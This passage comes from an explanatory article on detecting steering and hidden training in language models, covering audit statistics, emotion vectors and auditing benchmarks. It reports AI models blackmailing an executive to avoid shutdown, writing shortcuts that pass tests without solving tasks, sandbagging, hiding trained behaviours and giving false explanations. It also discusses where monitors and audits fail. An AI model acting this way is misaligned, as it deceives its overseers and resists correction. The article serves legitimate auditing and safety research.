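answers, where p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the new one. The value of z₁ depends on how often the outsider is willing to raise a false alarm, and z₂ on how often the test should catch a real change. With 5 per cent false alarms (z₁ = 1.645, testing only for a rise) and an 80 per cent chance of catching the change (z₂ = 0.842), n is about 3,000.

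This assumes that the outsider already suspects "goblin". If any of 10,000 words could be the one the model overuses, testing each at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce hundreds of false alarms. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of words. This makes each test much stricter (z₁ = 4.417) and raises the number of answers needed, n, to about 11,000, which is less than four times as many as for one word.

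Both figures also assume that the normal rate is known exactly. If the outsider has to estimate it from the same number of answers by the unmodified model, the requirement goes up:

| What the outsider is looking for | Normal rate known | Normal rate estimated from the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| One word, chosen in advance | 3,000 answers | 7,600 from each model |
| Any of 10,000 words | 11,000 answers | 34,000 from each model |

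The formula treats rare counts as normally distributed, which makes its estimates too low here. An exact calculation raises the figures in the first column to about 3,300 and 14,000. The answers must also be independent and come from the same mixture of questions, because answers to a batch of questions about fantasy games would mention goblins often anyway. An outsider who suspects a word after reading some answers has to test that suspicion on new ones.

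Researchers have built practical tests on the same principle. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. These simple features were enough to tell the models apart. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a model behind an online service with a trusted copy on the tester's own computer. Their test detects compressed weights, harmful fine-tuning, hidden prompts and outright substitution of another model. This helps a customer who wants to know whether a provider has changed anything, but a positive result doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

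### Without an unmodified model to compare with

Outsiders have a trusted copy to compare against only when a model's weights are public. For Grok or ChatGPT, they have at best some saved answers from an earlier version, and developers often withdraw old versions. They can instead compare the model's output with human writing or with other companies' models, but word frequencies may differ for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

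This uncertainty quickly increases the number of answers the outsider needs. Suppose the normal rate in the example could be anywhere from 1 to 2 in 1,000. To be safe, the outsider has to test against 2 in 1,000, which raises the number of answers needed for a single known word from 3,000 to about 25,000. If the normal rate could be as high as 2.75 in 1,000, no number of answers is enough, because an unmodified model might use the word just as often as the modified one.

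Readers didn't need a baseline to see that Grok's paragraph on farm attacks was irrelevant, because the question was about HBO. Relevance is less useful for judging a metaphor, since metaphors often draw on unrelated subjects. And if the pushed concept isn't a particular subject, outsiders have no word to count.

Investigators who can question a model at length do better than simple counting would suggest. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, the guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The most successful tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools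 for reading or changing activations did worse than the best text-based tools.

Minder and colleagues found that access to activations gave their investigator a large advantage. The investigator could question both the fine-tuned model and its original. With up to 50 exchanges, it identified the general purpose of the training in 39 per cent of 33 models. When it also received results based on the activation differences, it succeeded in 91 per cent with only five exchanges. Minder and colleagues measured activations before and after training, whereas the activation tools in *AuditBench* examined only the modified model. The advantage depended on narrow training, and it largely disappeared when the researchers mixed the training examples with an equal amount of ordinary text.

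Fine-tuning caused the behaviour in every model, so neither study tested whether an investigator could tell if training, a prompt or a push on an internal concept was responsible. Allowing ten guesses about a behaviour is also generous, and a correct guess identifies the behaviour but not its cause.

Outsiders mostly depend on what companies disclose to learn why a model keeps returning to one subject. Published prompts can reveal only whether the prompt is the cause, because a change in the weights or a steering vector doesn't appear in them. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, cautiously welcomed xAI's promise to publish its prompts but warned that it could turn out to be "transparency theater". She argues that companies should also disclose when they adjust a model's behaviour by hand after training, for example in response to the news or an executive's decision, and should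 keep audit trails for the model's outputs.

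## Can a push change behaviour and leave no sign in the text?

A push towards the Golden Gate Bridge is easy to notice because the model mentions the bridge. Other concepts, such as desperation, caution or a political leaning, concern how someone acts more than what they talk about. Pushing one of these can change which option a model picks. If the model might have picked the same option without the push, the answer looks ordinary.

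### Vectors for 171 emotions

The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories minus the average across all the emotions. Some vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral text.

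The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of a painkiller and asked for help getting more. The two messages differed by one digit, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was much more active for the dangerous dose.

To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud. They rated each activity with the Elo system from chess, in which an option gains points by winning comparisons. They then steered with an emotion vector while the model read the descriptions of half the activities. Pushing "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and pushing "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a steered activity would then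 win about 77 per cent of previously even choices with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

The model's answer in this test is a single letter, A or B, so it cannot contain a blissful or hostile word. The same push would probably be easier to recognise in a story, because emotion vectors also make related words more likely. The "desperate" vector, for example, makes "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely.

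An arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to explain the result. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each vector's normal activity had predicted the model's preferences.

### Cheating and blackmail

The researchers also steered the model in situations where it could do harm. In one, the model works as an email assistant and learns from company mail that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs without steering. Pushing "desperate" raised the rate and pushing "calm" lowered it. The model tested was an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

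Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate push increased blackmail, but under a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. An audit that counted only blackmail could have recorded an improvement even though the model had become more reckless.

In another test, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements. One task was to add up a list of numbers within an unrealistic time limit. As its attempts failed, the "desperate" vector became more active. The model eventually noticed that all the test cases shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Here too, pushing "desperate" increased cheating and pushing "calm" reduced it.

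Reducing "calm" and raising "desperate" both increased cheating, but they affected the text differently. Reducing "calm" made the model's writing agitated, with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a celebration when the tests passed. The model cheated just as often when "desperate" was raised, but in some cases its reasoning stayed methodical and composed.

This is the clearest example of a push that changes behaviour without changing the tone, but we can't tell from "in some cases" how often this happens. A programmer who read the shortcut carefully could see that it didn't solve the problem, but couldn't tell that a push had made the shortcut more likely, since the model sometimes cheats without steering.

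One possible but untested explanation for the difference is that "calm" affects tone more directly than "desperate" does. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's later training made "reflective" more active in the model and "exasperated" less so. A model that has learned to sound measured might still do so when pushed towards desperation, but not when pushed away from calm.

*Gemotions*, a replication on a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, found the same pattern in the blackmail scenario, but a much weaker one:

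| Push | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Calm added | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| Desperation added | 89% |
| Calm subtracted | 91% |

The model blackmailed so often without the push that there was little room for an increase. These differences would also be hard for an auditor to find. Distinguishing 86 from 89 per cent, with the same error rates as in the goblin example, would take about 1,500 runs with the push and 1,500 without it.

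Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't imply that the model feels anything. In *Do bots feel bad?*, an independent philosophical assessment, Williams (2026) accepts that the vectors influence behaviour but argues that the evidence doesn't establish that they work like emotions. The model uses the same vectors for itself, users and fictional characters, so a push might make it write as a desperate character would. Either way, someone reading the text faces the same problem.

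Williams proposes an experiment in which the change would be even harder to see. Researchers would collect ambiguous items that an unsteered model interprets positively about half the time, then push a positive or negative emotion and count how often the model interprets them positively. If the push works, each interpretation would still be reasonable, and the bias would be visible only in the totals.

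### Side effects that the label doesn't predict

An auditor who knows which concept someone pushed may still look for its effects in the wrong place. In its 2024 study of feature steering on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how often the model chose anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers to multiple-choice questions as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

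| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Immigration | not reported | 3.9 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |

The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration feature did, although it didn't seem to be active on text about immigration. Similarly, a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent.

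A feature's label describes the text on which the feature is active, but pushing the feature may also affect other subjects. Anthropic suggests that the concepts may be correlated inside the model. This is plausible for abortion and immigration, because the model learned from what people write, and people who oppose one often oppose the other. The result for political neutrality may be less strange than it looks, because anti-abortion answers rose from 32 to 50 per cent, which is an even split. The feature may have moved answers about immigration in the same direction.

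All these changes occurred in the range where the model's exam scores held up fairly well. An audit that tested only general knowledge would have passed all of these models. A user who asked a single question about immigration would have received an answer that many people would give.

Like the exam scores, these results are limited by small samples and multiple-choice questions. The steering covered the question as well as the answer, so it may have changed how the model interpreted the question. In preliminary tests, prompts had side effects comparable to those of steering, so an unexpected political lean isn't evidence of steering in particular.

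### Small changes in style

Pushing a disposition often changes the text, but in ways that are hard to see in a single answer. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters towards and away from 11 dispositions, such as seeking wealth or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A judge model scored steered and unsteered answers to the same questions on 15 qualities, including formality, depth of reasoning and use of evidence.

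Of 495 comparisons, one for each combination of model, disposition and quality, 424 showed a statistically significant difference. Steered answers were generally more ambiguous, contradicted themselves more and used more metaphors. Perplexity would not have revealed most of these differences, since its correlation with any quality was at most 0.38.

These results suggest that a push on a disposition leaves some trace in the text, but they don't give outsiders a practical way to detect it. With hundreds of questions for each disposition, even a small shift can be statistically significant if it is consistent. For 12 of the 15 qualities, the judge agreed only moderately with a human reader about whether steering had raised or lowered them. Most importantly, the researchers had an unsteered answer to each question, which outsiders usually lack.

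### What an output-only audit can establish

An output-only audit can prove that a model does something. One transcript of blackmail is enough to show that a model can blackmail someone, and repeated runs show how often it does so in the tested scenario. As in the Grok and goblin cases, the transcripts alone don't show why the model does it.

Steered models can write well, sound confident and give sensible reasons, so none of these is evidence that a model has not been steered. Unsteered models also give false explanations. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained some models to make yes-or-no decisions by one rule while confidently explaining them by another. For example, a model might base its decision on whether logging was switched off but cite the user's permissions in its explanation. Each explanation could sound sensible even though it named none of the facts behind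 the decision.

Text-based audits seem to work best when the model more or less states the problem in its output. *How to train your model organism* (2026) had an AI investigator look for biases that researchers had trained into models for clinical use. The more often a model mentioned its bias, the more successful the investigator was with text alone (a correlation of 0.79). A push that changes a model's choices but not its explanations would be hard for such an investigator to detect.

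A clean set of answers does limit how common a behaviour can be. Suppose an auditor reads n independent answers and finds no case of it. The highest rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean answers, the auditor can say that the behaviour probably occurs in no more than 0.1 per cent of answers to questions of that kind. But if only 30 of the 3,000 questions involved impossible programming tasks, the limit for those tasks is about 10 per cent, and if none did, the answers set no limit for them.

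The limit also applies only to behaviour the auditor would recognise. An auditor who checked 3,000 answers for blackmail would learn nothing about a shift in the model's opinions on immigration. To find that shift, the auditor would have to ask about immigration and know how the unsteered model answers.

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that standard tests find only the differences their designers had in mind. They had a language model describe how two models' outputs differed. An improved version of this approach did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and typically found more abstract differences. The approach therefore suits audits of dispositions, but only if the auditor has another version to compare with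 and asks questions that the two versions answer differently.

### Looking for the push itself

An auditor with access to the running system can check for a push directly instead of inferring it from its effects. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would reveal further training but not a push, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. The instructions to add a vector are in the software that runs the model or in its settings, so the auditor has to inspect those too and confirm that the company uses the same version to answer its customers.

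Comparing activations is more direct. The auditor gives exactly the same text to the system in use and to a trusted copy with the same weights, then subtracts one set of activations from the other. If someone adds αv after a certain layer, the difference there is

(h + αv) − h = αv

Before the steered layer, the activations with and without steering are the same apart from small rounding errors. At that layer, they differ by the same vector at every steered token, whatever the text is about. With clamping, the difference varies in length from token to token but stays on the same line. Each later layer transforms the difference, making it harder to interpret.

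This comparison doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it would work for "desperate" as well as for the bridge. Both sets of activations must come from the same text, because if each model wrote its own answer, the texts would soon diverge, and so would the activations. The auditor also needs activations from the system that serves the public, since a separate copy might not have the push.

The auditor could then compare the recovered vector with known concept vectors. A close match to "desperate" would suggest which concept had been pushed, but it wouldn't reveal all the effects of the push. For example, an auditor who recovered Anthropic's anti-abortion vector would have had little reason to test its effect on opinions about immigration.

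Without a trusted copy, the auditor can still measure how active known concepts are. Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors such as "desperate" for sudden increases, as an early warning of harmful behaviour. This could also help detect steering. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors normally track the emotion relevant to the current passage rather than a lasting mood, so one that stayed highly active through a recipe, a tax question and a poem would be suspicious. But this works only if the auditor monitors the right vector, and a set of emotion vectors wouldn't include one for loyalty to a particular company.

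Asking the model whether it is being steered is a weaker check. Even models trained to detect steering, as in *Steering Awareness*, recognise some kinds of vector much better than others.

### Audits with and without internal access

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much access to a model's internals helps an investigator, with mixed results. All of them use models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, not models under a push.

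Zhong and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They trained 720 small models, each of which makes yes-or-no decisions by its own hidden rule about one to four of ten facts. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict its other decisions, with or without the output of one tool for examining the model's internals. The researchers prove a limit on how much such a tool can help even an ideal investigator:

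gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I)

Here I is the mutual information between the tool's output and the model's next decision, given what the investigator already knows from the text. If the model has truthfully explained its rule, the tool's output adds little information, so I and the possible gain are both close to zero.

The experiments matched this. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools, which measured how strongly each fact influenced the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a method for tracing circuits gave no reliable benefit. According to the researchers, those tools mostly showed which facts the model was reading, not which ones determined its decision. An auditor who finds that a concept is active in a steered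 model would face the same problem, because an active concept doesn't necessarily influence the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the value of internal tools depended on the models' training. The tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned a hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had received only the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

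One audit tool used steering to make the models more honest. It lowered the audit's overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent because the steered models often confabulated, confessing to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

An investigator can also fail to use helpful evidence from inside a model. One model had a hidden habit of writing programs that worked only on the test cases, much like the cheating in Anthropic's study. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a direct clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, an autoencoder helped the investigator discover a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16, but two tools that used only text succeeded in 15 of 16.

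A model's internals can show something that its answer denies. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer as if it knew the user's gender but to deny knowing it when asked. Tools that read the model's internals often picked up the gender and helped a second model guess it. The same tools didn't help when applied to the original model, so the signal came from the training. But the best text-based methods did better, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time in two of the study's three settings. One reason is that a model can refuse a question without the secret becoming active, which leaves the internal tools with nothing to find. A push that stays on for the whole answer would still leave them something to find.

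Even skilled people can fail to detect deliberate underperformance when they have access to a model's internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute in which human auditors correctly classified only one of five models as deliberately underperforming or not, and only two of five when they could also train the models. At first they wrongly suspected all three of the models that were not underperforming. Results from five models are weak evidence about average success rates, but the false alarms are a practical problem because an auditor who suspects every unusual model can't tell a company which one has a problem.

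A change is easier to detect when an investigator can compare activations from before and after it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, an AI investigator given such a comparison identified the general purpose of a model's training in 82 per cent of cases before asking any questions. With five questions, it also identified specific details in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent for an investigator that had 50 questions but no activations. In a smaller test on models trained to believe false facts, the comparison worked about as well when the "before" activations came from an earlier version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

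However, broad training of the kind that turns a model into an assistant left few or no readable traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of internal tools carry over from behaviours researchers implant to those that arise naturally. A fixed push should be easier to find than either kind of behaviour, because it adds the same vector at every steered token. That advantage depends on having a trusted copy of the model and access to the system in use, and the public usually has neither.
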